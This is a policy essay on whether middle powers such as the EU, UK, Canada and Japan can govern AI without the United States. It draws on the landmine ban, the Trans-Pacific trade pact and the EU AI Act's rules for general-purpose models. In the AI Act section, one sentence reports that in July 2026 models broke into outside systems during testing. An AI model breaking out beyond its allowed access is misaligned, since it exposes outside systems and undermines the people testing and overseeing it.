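# Can Europe and the middle powers lead AI governance without the United States?

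## What middle powers would have to supply when the United States abstains

AI governance means deciding how people may build and use artificial intelligence. It includes laws and the technical standards, safety tests and scientific assessments that lawmakers rely on. Most of it happens within individual countries, but the most capable systems cross borders. Companies in the United States and China build most frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability yet reached, and people everywhere else use them.

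The US government rejects international governance of AI. Governments of countries with no frontier AI developer therefore have to decide whether to write rules and agree on the scientific facts among themselves, and to judge how trying would affect their standing in Washington and Beijing. The eight actors most likely to try are the United Kingdom, France, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and the European Union.

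### What counts as an AI middle power

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) defines an "AI middle power" as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but can still influence how companies deploy their models, through its market, regional influence or rule-making. Its government has to deal with models from companies it can neither license nor tax. The paper takes its threshold for a frontier developer from California's Senate Bill 53, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both build general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks), but outside estimates from July 2026 put both companies below the threshold. A single very large training run by either company could therefore move its country out of the middle-power category.

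The term "middle power" is much older than AI and still has no agreed definition, thresholds or list of members, according to an essay from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. The essay traces the term to the sixteenth-century Italian diplomat Giovanni Botero, who wrote of states strong enough to stand without help from others. Some candidates would reject it, including India, which expects to be a great power, and France and the United Kingdom, which used to be great powers and keep their permanent seats on the UN Security Council. The term also fits the EU awkwardly. Emerson (2026), in *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity*, points out that EU members, when united, could add up to a leading global power, and prefers the word "like-minded".

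Writers on AI have also disagreed about which countries count as middle powers. The policy researcher Anton Leicht limited the term to the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues did not require wealth, because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample. Their definition depends on the lack of a frontier AI developer, so the places it covers may have little else in common.

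The eight differ widely in population, alliances and approach to regulation. Emerson gives populations of 6 million for Singapore, 41 million for Canada, 52 million for South Korea, 67 million for France, 69 million for the United Kingdom, 123 million for Japan, 450 million for the EU and 1,476 million for India. France is counted both separately and as part of the EU, whose laws it must follow. India belongs to the BRICS group alongside China and Russia. The EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India belong to Pax Silica, the US-led grouping on AI, chip and mineral supply chains, but Canada does not. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists Canada's absence among the criticisms of the project. On regulation, Emerson puts the EU at the strict end, Japan at the soft end and the United Kingdom between the EU and the United States.

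Middle powers have a similar place in the AI economy, but they can still disagree on plenty, as James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis told GZERO Media in September 2026. That week EU members had quarrelled over lifting sanctions on two Russian oligarchs, one of them politically useful to France and the other a counter-demand from Luxembourg. The Carnegie essay's forecast seems safer than expecting a standing bloc. It is that shifting groups of middle powers will join some projects and skip others.

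### What Washington has refused

The American position was taking shape by September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the UN would not dictate American AI policy (Lexington Institute, *Kratsios On AI*). He was blunter at an AI summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, saying, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) led with that line the same day.

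Kratsios argued that governance should answer to the needs of particular people, and so "it must be local". He said that central control would slow the adoption of useful tools and could end in tyranny, and that a policy built around speculative risks would protect the companies that already dominate and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. Instead of common rules, he offered American technology, which other countries could buy, run on their own soil and adapt to their own languages.

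In June 2026 the State Department turned this into a declaration that other governments could sign. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented the declaration, on "AI opportunity", at a Pax Silica summit in Washington and said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". Thirty-five countries signed, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Decode39's *America's new tech doctrine is built around trusted allies* summarises an essay in which Helberg argued that governments that want to own every layer of their technology, from chips to models, would spend enormous sums copying what already exists, and that a sovereign country is one that can contribute the next breakthrough. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau, who spoke the same day, on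 the need to "dispel the myth of AI global governance" at the United Nations and at the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China was then setting up.

On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them 'globalist scheme'* reports. He was answering a call by leaders of more than 20 countries for binding safety measures on advanced AI, which neither the United States nor China had signed. But Trump did promise to watch AI through the Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The next day Kratsios told the Security Council that a prosperous future "will not be secured by a global regulator", MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence'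 Push to UN Security Council* reports. He welcomed international dialogue but warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to Anews. He said Americans would regulate for Americans and urged other countries to "do the same for your people".

The United States abstains from only part of AI governance. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that it signed the New Delhi summit's declaration after staying out of the Paris one the year before. According to Kratsios, the administration works with American developers on testing new models. In the week of Trump's speech, it was also discussing with China a channel for AI concerns. It rejects any international body or set of rules with authority over AI. Taken literally, that position leaves every other government free to legislate at home.

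The case for local rules is good when the rules govern how AI is used. A hospital in Seoul and a bank in Mumbai face different risks, and their own regulators understand those risks better than a UN office would. The case is much weaker for anything a developer fixes during training. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. The developer's choice of training data and safety tuning determines whether a model can generate it, and people can then do so wherever the model is available. A government that regulates only for its own people acts after a company abroad has already made that choice.

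### Carney's call for coalitions

The best-known political answer to American withdrawal came a month before the New Delhi summit, in a speech with only one sentence about AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, gave it at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, in a week when Trump kept calling for the annexation of Greenland, as paNOW's *Carney calls on middle powers to band together in World Economic Forum speech* (2026) reported. In *Davos 2026*, Carney (2026) conceded that American dominance had "helped provide public goods", among them open sea lanes and a stable financial system. He said countries like Canada had accepted the hypocrisies of that order because they gained from it, but the great powers were now using tariffs and supply chains as weapons, and the bargain had stopped working.

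Carney's remedy was "different coalitions for different issues". A country that bargains alone with a much stronger one accepts what it is offered and, worse, competes with its neighbours to be the most accommodating. Countries can share the cost of independence by investing in resilience together, which is cheaper than each doing so alone. On AI, Carney said that Canada was working with like-minded democracies so as not to be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyper-scalers". Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest data centres.

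Carney did not say how any of this would work. In a March speech to the Australian Parliament, he listed five fields for such coalitions, including digital policy and AI. At the UN six months later, the leaders of France, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Japan all praised cooperation, but GZERO Media still found no strategy that the middle powers had agreed on.

### Does cooperation need a hegemon?

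Carney's account of what American power used to provide follows an argument that international relations scholars have debated since the 1970s. A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it. For example, any government can read a scientific assessment once it is published online, including governments that did not help fund it. Everyone therefore has a reason to let somebody else pay, but if nobody pays, the good is not produced.

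The economist Charles Kindleberger thought that international economic stability was a good of this kind. The world economy had been unusually open under British dominance in the late nineteenth century and again under American dominance in the mid-twentieth. Webb and Krasner set out the reasoning in *Hegemonic stability theory* (1989). Small and medium-sized countries are all tempted to free-ride, and only a hegemon, a state strong enough to create and uphold international rules largely by itself, has both the means and the motive to provide stability alone. Kindleberger concluded that a stable world economy needs exactly one stabilizer. If the same holds for AI, the eight cannot succeed without a hegemon.

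Two replies to hegemonic stability theory from the 1980s are more encouraging for middle powers. In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, Snidal (1985) distinguished a benevolent version of the theory, in which the hegemon provides the good and others ride free, from a coercive version, in which it makes them contribute. Both assume that the good is public and that states cannot act collectively to provide it. Snidal thought the second assumption was probably false. If a few states can see that their joint benefit exceeds the cost, they can agree to supply the good themselves while others ride free.

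Suppose, purely for illustration, that a yearly assessment of AI risks costs 100 and each of eight governments gains 20 from having it. None will pay 100 to gain 20. A hegemon that gained 150 would pay the full cost and let the others read the assessment for free. Without a hegemon, the eight governments would still gain 160 in total, and if they split the cost equally, each would come out 7.5 ahead.

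| Governments that pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each government that stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.5 | 7.5 | (none stays out) |
| 7 | 14.3 | 5.7 | 20 |
| 6 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 20 |
| 5 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 4 | 25 | −5 | 20 |

Staying out always looks better than paying, but the temptation to leave is limited when only six governments pay, because no seventh payer would make up for one that left. The remaining five would gain nothing by carrying on, and if they stopped, the government that left would lose its own gain of 3.3. Six is therefore the smallest group that can hold together, and each member has a selfish reason to stay. Governments are likely to quarrel over which two get to ride free. Unequal benefits can shrink the group further. If one member gains 70, that member and two others that gain 20 each can cover the cost with 10 to spare.

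This assumes that the hegemon merely stays away. If it instead punished every payer with tariffs worth 10, each would end up 2.5 worse off than if the assessment did not exist, even with all eight paying, and the group would collapse. A reward of 10 for staying out would also break up the group, because taking part yields only 7.5. A coalition that could survive without the United States might therefore not survive its active opposition, and the size of the threats and offers matters as much as the size of the assessment.

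In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) reached a similar conclusion from the study of institutions. He distinguished cooperation from harmony, in which each state's selfish policy happens to suit the others and no state has to change its policy. Cooperation starts from an actual or possible conflict, and governments achieve it by adjusting their policies to one another, often through bargaining and sometimes through threats. Keohane argued that it can emerge without a hegemon when the shared interests are important enough and other conditions hold. But the international regimes that organise it (the shared principles, rules and procedures in a field) are easier to maintain than to create.

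That last point is a problem for the middle powers. Keohane was writing about trade and money, where the United States had built the institutions after 1945 and others could keep them running as it lost interest. In AI there were few institutions to inherit when the United States turned away, so the eight mostly have to create them, which is harder. They would also need some organisation of their own. Bailin, in *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* (2000), argues that several powerful countries can jointly do a hegemon's work, but only inside an institution that limits mistrust and broken promises.

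### Three goods with different requirements

Money was the only obstacle in the worked example. For AI governance that is true of one good out of three.

A scientific assessment needs money and experts, but it doesn't need Washington's permission. A panel reads the published research and writes down what it can agree on. The United Kingdom already hosts the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, and the UK Government's *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security* (2025) presents it to the Security Council as one of the country's main contributions. The small-group argument fits this good almost perfectly. The weak point is access to data, because a panel can assess only what has been disclosed. Schwab and colleagues cite an analysis from Chatham House, the London think tank, which names private firms' control of data about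 what models can do as one of the obstacles to global coordination.

Testing requires access to the models. Evaluators give a model dangerous or difficult tasks, such as breaking into a computer system, and record how far it gets, preferably before its public release. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute does this work, and the British government says it has more dedicated researchers than any counterpart. However large its budget, an institute needs the developer's consent unless a law compels access, and the developer's home government may object. An institute can keep its test results secret, unlike a published report, which makes Snidal's first assumption doubtful here. This secrecy is useful to the middle powers because their institutes can offer the results to partners in exchange for contributions.

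To make binding rules, a government needs power over the developer or its market. Binding rules can be enforced with penalties, unlike soft law such as guidance, voluntary codes and declarations. The American government can give orders to an American company directly. A middle power can fine the company's local business or shut it out, but the effect depends on how much the company earns there. Kratsios said in New Delhi that more than three quarters of the billion people who use America's leading AI platforms are outside the United States. This is the best argument for using market access this way, though he didn't intend it as one. User numbers are only a rough guide to revenue, and a government that shuts a company out also cuts its own people off from the product. Still, a market of that size gives governments bargaining power if they act together.

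Leicht doubts that middle powers can use it. According to Schwab and colleagues, Leicht argues that the EU's AI Act has faltered through repeated delays, that its enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile, and that no international instrument can bind an American government that treats AI as a strategic imperative. On this view, middle powers should regulate how people deploy models, not how developers build them. Schwab and colleagues agree that middle powers acting one by one cannot write treaties that constrain the leading laboratories, but think these governments can build the operational machinery around such treaties. They consider the sceptical case unproven as long as nobody has recorded which duties these governments have actually imposed.

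The disagreement narrows when each good is considered separately. Emma Ashford of the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, told GZERO Media that middle powers do best on narrow issues where they avoid confronting the United States or China. A scientific report fits that description very well. Lewis said in the same article that middle powers can effect change only by persuading one of those two countries to change its mind, and that they lack the coercive power to do it. That is close to the truth for binding rules on frontier developers, unless control over access to a market gives middle powers enough coercive power.

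### Four questions for the cases

The record of actual attempts has to settle the rest, and the same four questions apply to each.

1. What did the group supply?
2. Does it bind those who build frontier models?
3. Did it hold without Washington?
4. Did it move its members away from the United States or toward China?

Leaders who call for binding measures have not yet supplied them, and a testing institute that no developer lets in provides only offices and staff. A law counts as binding developers only if it places a duty, with penalties, on the company that trains the model. Many AI laws instead put their duties on businesses that use or resell a model, which may be sensible but does not change the decisions made in training.

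An arrangement may have to hold without the United States because it never joined, because it joined and then left, or because it is trying to break the arrangement up. The worked example suggests that the last situation is by far the hardest to survive. American companies may also act differently from their government. A developer in California may follow a European rule or open its models to British testers while the White House denounces global governance.

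The fourth question requires measuring movement away from Washington and movement toward Beijing separately, because a country can drift from Washington without moving closer to Beijing, or deal with both. Carney announced a new strategic partnership with China in the same speech that praised like-minded democracies. It is harder to establish why a country moved than whether it did. In August 2026, tariff talks between Canada and the United States collapsed, Washington put a 50% levy on at least $20 billion of Canadian goods, and Ottawa matched it. Carney said the talks failed partly because the United States demanded a limit on Canada's freedom to form new trade alliances. GZERO Media's report on the dispute does not mention AI rules, so a Canadian turn toward Europe after that summer would be poor evidence that AI governance had caused it.

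## Two earlier agreements made without Washington: the landmine ban and the Pacific trade pact

Middle powers have gone ahead without the United States before. In 1997 Canada and a few partners secured a treaty banning antipersonnel landmines, which the United States did not sign. Twenty years later Japan and ten other countries revived a Pacific trade agreement after the United States withdrew from it. Both agreements are still in force, but how useful they are as models for AI depends on why they worked.

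### How Canada got around a veto

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes close, and it can stay live for decades after a war. In the early 1990s several governments began to doubt that mines were worth the harm they did to civilians and UN peacekeepers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy* (2024). The obvious place to ban them was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In May 1996, at the end of a long review, the members tightened the limits on mines but did not ban them.

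Canada then invited governments that wanted a ban to Ottawa in October 1996. They agreed to seek a binding treaty as soon as possible, and Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them back to sign one by the end of 1997. Austria drafted a text, and a conference in Oslo adopted the final version in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, so no country had a veto. The Ottawa Convention came into force in March 1999.

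President Clinton had already stopped American forces from using most long-lasting mines, and in November 1996 the United States proposed a UN resolution calling for a ban. The General Assembly passed it the next month with its operative wording unchanged. But Clinton wanted to keep mines in the demilitarized zone between North and South Korea. The Oslo text had no exception for Korea, and the United States did not sign.

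Members of the landmine ban must immediately stop using, making, stockpiling and transferring antipersonnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). The campaign, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that won the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize, is the main source of figures on the ban's progress, though it also wants the ban to succeed.

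### What the ban changed

The convention has 162 members, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Ninety-four of them have finished destroying their stocks, which totaled more than 55 million mines, and 32 have cleared every minefield they knew of. The convention's deadlines have been less effective, and it sets no fine for missing them. Greece was due to finish destroying its stocks by March 2008 and still has some. The campaign's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025) lists 32 members that still had mines to clear, 26 of which had been clearing them for at least 20 years.

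The United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, South Korea and Singapore never joined the landmine ban. Three of them, India, South Korea and Singapore, are among the eight AI middle powers. In 2025 the campaign listed 12 countries outside the convention that made or acquired antipersonnel mines or had not ruled out making them. A year later there were 15, and Human Rights Watch names India, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and South Korea as apparently active producers or developers. Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia have used mines recently.

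Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10% more than in 2024, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). This total is a poor measure of whether the ban works, because half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which are not members. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that Syria's casualties rose by more than 50% as civilians went home after the fall of the Assad government. The total also includes casualties from unexploded shells and home-made devices. Factory-made antipersonnel mines caused only 1,540 of the 6,279 casualties in 2024, though that was three times as many as in 2020. The ban emptied most members' arsenals but has done much less about wars fought by governments and militias that never accepted it.

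### American practice without an American signature

The United States followed much of the convention for years, then stopped.

| Year | American policy on antipersonnel mines |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Moratorium on exports |
| 1996 | Clinton ends the use of mines that do not switch themselves off, except in Korea |
| 2004 | Bush allows those mines only in Korea, and nowhere after 2010 |
| 2014 | Obama ends production and purchases, and restricts use to Korea |
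| 2020 | Trump lets commanders use self-deactivating mines anywhere |
| 2022 | Biden brings back the Korea-only policy |
| 2024 | Biden sends mines to Ukraine |
| 2025 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancels the 2022 policy |

*Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that since the 1990s the United States had used banned mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, had made no new ones, and had transferred none until it shipped some to Ukraine. It is hard to know how much of this restraint the convention caused, since the first two steps in the table came before it. But it gave later presidents a standard to work toward. In 2014 the State Department said it was looking for alternatives to mines that would let the United States join eventually, and the policies of Obama and Biden matched the convention's main provisions everywhere except Korea.

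But a policy that rests on a president's preference is easy to reverse. Hegseth's memo of 2 December 2025 called mines a "force multiplier", according to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*. If the United States had joined the landmine ban, it would have had to give six months' notice of withdrawal before allowing their use.

### Why five European members left

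No member left the convention for 26 years. Then Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. All five are EU members on or near Russia's border, and they gave Russia's invasion of Ukraine as their reason for leaving. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, about a quarter of the total that members have destroyed. Finland plans to start making a million in 2028.

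Ukraine could not leave, because the convention does not allow a country to withdraw during a war. In July 2025 Ukraine announced it would "suspend" the convention instead, which is also unlawful, and it has since made and used mines. The other members rejected the suspension but expressed only "regret" about the five withdrawals. Abramson reports that New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this wording was too weak.

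The landmine convention lost members where a hostile neighbour outside it was using mines on a large scale, and where governments had come to think they needed mines too. American absence did not cause these withdrawals.

Washington mattered more as a donor. Governments could destroy their own stocks of mines without American help, but clearing land in poor countries relied on American money. In 2024 foreign donors gave $761 million for clearing mines and helping victims, and the three largest were the United States, Germany and the EU. Affected countries spent another $306 million on their own programmes. In 2025 the United States froze its funding, and Ruth Bottomley, who tracks the money for the *Landmine Monitor*, told UN News (2025) that dependence on a few big donors had left the work vulnerable.

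### How eleven countries kept the Trans-Pacific Partnership

The Trans-Pacific Partnership was a trade agreement among twelve countries that produced nearly 40% of the world's output. The United States withdrew in January 2017, which meant the agreement could not take effect. Its terms required ratification by countries with 85% of the group's combined GDP, and the American economy was more than half of the total. The eleven remaining countries therefore needed a new treaty even if they wanted to change nothing.

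The countries left in the Pacific trade pact took less than a year to agree on the core of a new one. In May 2017 ministers asked officials for options, and by November they had agreed to keep the old text "with the exception of a limited set of provisions", according to the statement that Intellectual Property Watch (2017) published. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) is a few pages long. It adopts the original agreement by reference and lists what no longer applies. It needed only six ratifications and took effect in December 2018.

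DFAT's *CPTPP suspensions explained*, a fact sheet from Australia's foreign ministry, lists 22 suspended provisions. Eleven concern intellectual property. Members no longer had to:

- protect copyright for 70 years after the author's death
- extend drug patents when marketing approval took too long
- give makers of biologic medicines at least five years of protection for their test data
- set up a legal framework for internet providers to help copyright holders

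Outside intellectual property, the members narrowed foreign investors' right to take governments to arbitration. A few changes were minor, such as a new start date for Brunei's commitments on coal.

American negotiators had pushed for the intellectual property rules, as MercoPress' *Uruguay joins Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP)* (2025) notes. The other countries had presumably accepted them in return for access to the American market, and had no reason to keep the rules once that access was gone. They suspended the rules instead of deleting them, and can restore any of them by consensus, which left them something to offer if the United States came back. They also agreed that any member could ask for a review if the original agreement was about to take effect or looked unlikely ever to do so, according to the Canada Gazette's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*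 (2020).

The members kept most of what they wanted from each other. The Asian Trade Centre's *CPTPP suspensions* found that nearly all of the agreement would take effect on the first day, including the opening of services markets and most of the tariff cuts.

### Who joined, and who is still waiting

The United States has not returned. The United Kingdom joined in December 2024, and the twelve members now produce just over 15% of world GDP, according to the New Zealand Government's *New Zealand welcomes Costa Rica joining CPTPP* (2026). The members include four of the eight AI middle powers: Canada, Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

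That welcome to Costa Rica was premature. Its negotiators finished in May 2026, but in October President Laura Fernández shelved the agreement for domestic reasons and dismissed the trade minister. Dairy, beef and palm oil producers feared competition from New Zealand, Australia and Malaysia, and the governing party worried about rural votes in the 2028 municipal elections, according to Infobae's *Claves para entender el motivo por el que Costa Rica rechazó adherirse* (2026).

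Other countries still want to join the Pacific trade pact. On 27 November 2026 its members agreed to open accession talks with Indonesia, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates, and to set up a small support office in Japan, according to VietnamPlus' *CPTPP charts new course for development following 11th Commission Meeting* (2026). Talks with Uruguay are under way. VietnamPlus' *Le CPTPP trace une nouvelle voie pour son développement* (2026) reports that the members also created a platform for cooperation against economic coercion.

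China and Taiwan both applied to join in September 2021, and La Nación's *Mientras Costa Rica frenó su ingreso, ocho países avanzan para unirse* (2026) lists both as applicants. More than five years after they applied, the members have not agreed to open talks with either. Every accession needs the consent of all the members, so China did not automatically take over the agreement after the United States left.

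The members' gains are harder to estimate. Vietnam's trade with the other members reached $124.5 billion in 2025, up 11.9% from 2024, according to Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam advances CPTPP agenda as 2026 Chair* (2026). Some of that growth would have happened without the pact.

The CPTPP did not need a large donor, because each member lowered its own barriers in exchange for lower barriers abroad. The group ran for almost eight years before it agreed to open an office. Countries also had little temptation to free-ride, which is the main difficulty in the small-group argument, because a country's exporters cannot claim the agreement's tariffs unless the country joins. The United States made the agreement smaller by leaving, but it could not stop Japan from cutting tariffs on Canadian goods.

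### What carries over to AI

The landmine ban showed that when a consensus forum is stuck, the governments that want a rule can write a text outside it, vote on it and invite the rest to sign later. Norway used the same approach for cluster munitions in 2007. Nothing about AI prevents a group of governments, small or large, from doing the same.

When the United States left the Pacific trade pact, the other eleven countries kept the shared text, suspended the parts that only Washington wanted and left room for the United States to return, which is one way to handle an American departure. The pact also fits Keohane's point that institutions are easier to maintain than to create, since the eleven inherited a finished agreement. The Ottawa landmine treaty is more encouraging for AI because the ban was new, though even then the United States had spent 1996 campaigning for one at the UN.

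Some governments worried in 1996 that nobody could verify a ban on mines. The campaign has since published 28 yearly reports, without needing any government's permission, that name producers and count casualties, including in countries that never joined. A scientific panel on AI could follow this example, but it would have less evidence. Mines leave evidence in fields and hospitals, while a dangerous ability in an unreleased model may leave none outside the company that trained it.

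The analogy mostly fails for binding rules on frontier models. Canada could destroy its own mines and Japan could cut its own tariffs, but AI middle powers, as Schwab and colleagues define them, have no frontier developer and so have nothing comparable to give up. Even without the United States, members of the landmine ban destroyed more than 55 million mines, while the American stockpile in 2022 was about 3 million. A treaty on training frontier models that neither the United States nor China joined would cover no frontier developer.

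For governments, the closest equivalent to giving up mines would be giving up certain uses of AI in their own armies, police forces and welfare offices. The precedents support such an agreement well, because each government could keep its promise whatever Washington did, and its own citizens would benefit.

CPTPP members were offering each other market access, whereas an AI coalition would be threatening to take it away from companies based elsewhere, which would also hurt the coalition's own people. This difference weakens the trade analogy, even though tariffs also affect foreign companies and AI middle powers also control access to their markets. Costa Rica's government dropped a finished trade deal under pressure from farmers, and a government that blocked a popular AI model would probably face complaints from many more voters.

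Outsiders can also do more damage with AI than with landmines. A mine laid in Myanmar mostly endangers people in and around Myanmar, but people almost anywhere can use a model released in California or Hangzhou. The European withdrawals suggest that members might also leave an AI agreement. Finland accepted the landmine ban until it decided that restraint next to Russia had become dangerous. France might decide the same about limits on training if it came to see Mistral as necessary for national security.

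Neither precedent shows what happens when Washington tries to break up an agreement. In 1997 the United States failed to get an exception for Korea in the landmine ban and stayed out. In 2017 it left the Trans-Pacific Partnership and let the other members go ahead with a successor, the CPTPP. It did not use tariffs against Canada over the landmine ban or make Japan choose between the CPTPP and its alliance with the United States.

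## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, places duties on companies, whereas the landmine ban and the Pacific trade pact placed duties only on the governments that joined them. The Act applies to any company that offers a model in Europe, wherever the company is based. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues compared, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

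The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Companies' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to punish breaches a year later. By early December 2026 it had asked many companies for information but had not fined any of them.

### Which models the Act covers

The Act defines general-purpose models by their "significant generality". Because this is hard to measure, the Commission's guidelines cover models that can generate language and took more than 10^23 computing operations to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

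Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". A model is presumed to have them if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold that Schwab and colleagues use to define a frontier developer. A French model could therefore face the stricter rules while France still counts as a middle power.

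Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and the Act allows for errors in both directions. A provider can contest the presumption by showing that a model above the threshold lacks dangerous capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. It can change the threshold as training becomes more efficient, without a new law.

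The rules also apply to AI agents, systems that take actions such as running code or using websites. The European Commission tells companies that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and that a model's autonomy and use of tools can count toward a systemic-risk designation.

Models put on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the rules. The Act excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. That exclusion became important in July 2026, when models broke into outside systems during testing.

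### What providers have to do

Article 53 gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and hand it to the AI Office on request
- give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do
- follow a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including requests from rights holders to leave their work out
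- publish a summary of the content it used for training

Providers of open-source models do not have to supply the technical documentation or the information for businesses unless the model poses a systemic risk. A company from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

Most of these duties concern disclosure. A provider could meet all of them and still release a dangerous model. Article 55, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, goes further but applies only to models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from the model's development. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) also lists duties to report serious incidents and to secure the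 model against attackers.

These risks include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or how far a provider must reduce a risk before release.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

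The Code of Practice fills in some of that detail in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply whether or not a provider signs. A provider that does not sign must show that it complies in another way that the Commission finds adequate. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, which can help a company that has signed.

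Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that signed the whole Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's X, which offers the Grok chatbot, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign the Code.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are American companies, and they accepted a European document on how to test and secure their models even though their government rejects global governance of AI. X accepted the chapter that comes closest to governing how developers build models and declined the two that mostly concern disclosure and copyright. The lists do not show how much any company changed to comply. A company that already tested its models thoroughly could sign the safety chapter without changing much.

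### Powers and fines

The Commission's mildest power, under Article 91, is to request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must include a deadline and a warning about fines for wrong or misleading answers.

If the answers are not enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and it can appoint outside experts. It can demand access to the model through an API or by other means, including the source code. The AI Office can have a company fined for refusing access, whereas the UK's AI Security Institute needs the developer's consent.

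Article 93 lets the Commission tell a provider to comply with its disclosure duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act calls these orders "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after the AI Office has evaluated the model and found serious grounds for concern. Using this power well therefore depends on the AI Office's ability to test frontier models. If a provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter.

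Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Suppose a developer had a turnover of €20 billion. The maximum fine would be:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

For a large developer, the maximum fine equals about eleven days of sales in the year used to calculate it. If the developer's turnover had doubled since that year, the fine would equal five or six days of current sales. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could owe €15 million, or 15% of its turnover, so the maximum is proportionally much harsher for a small European developer than for a large American one.

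Soares reports that in July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, a separate EU law on large online platforms. Under the AI Act, a developer would need a turnover of almost €30 billion to face a fine that large. Losing the right to sell a model in Europe would probably hurt the largest companies more than the fine.

To fine a company, the Commission has to show that the breach was intentional or negligent and let the company respond to its preliminary findings. The company can then challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

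### What the AI Omnibus delayed

The EU amended the Act days before enforcement began. The AI Omnibus, a package of changes the Commission proposed in November 2025, took effect on 27 July 2026. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) reports that the rules for "high-risk" uses, which include certain uses in employment and law enforcement, moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and that those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

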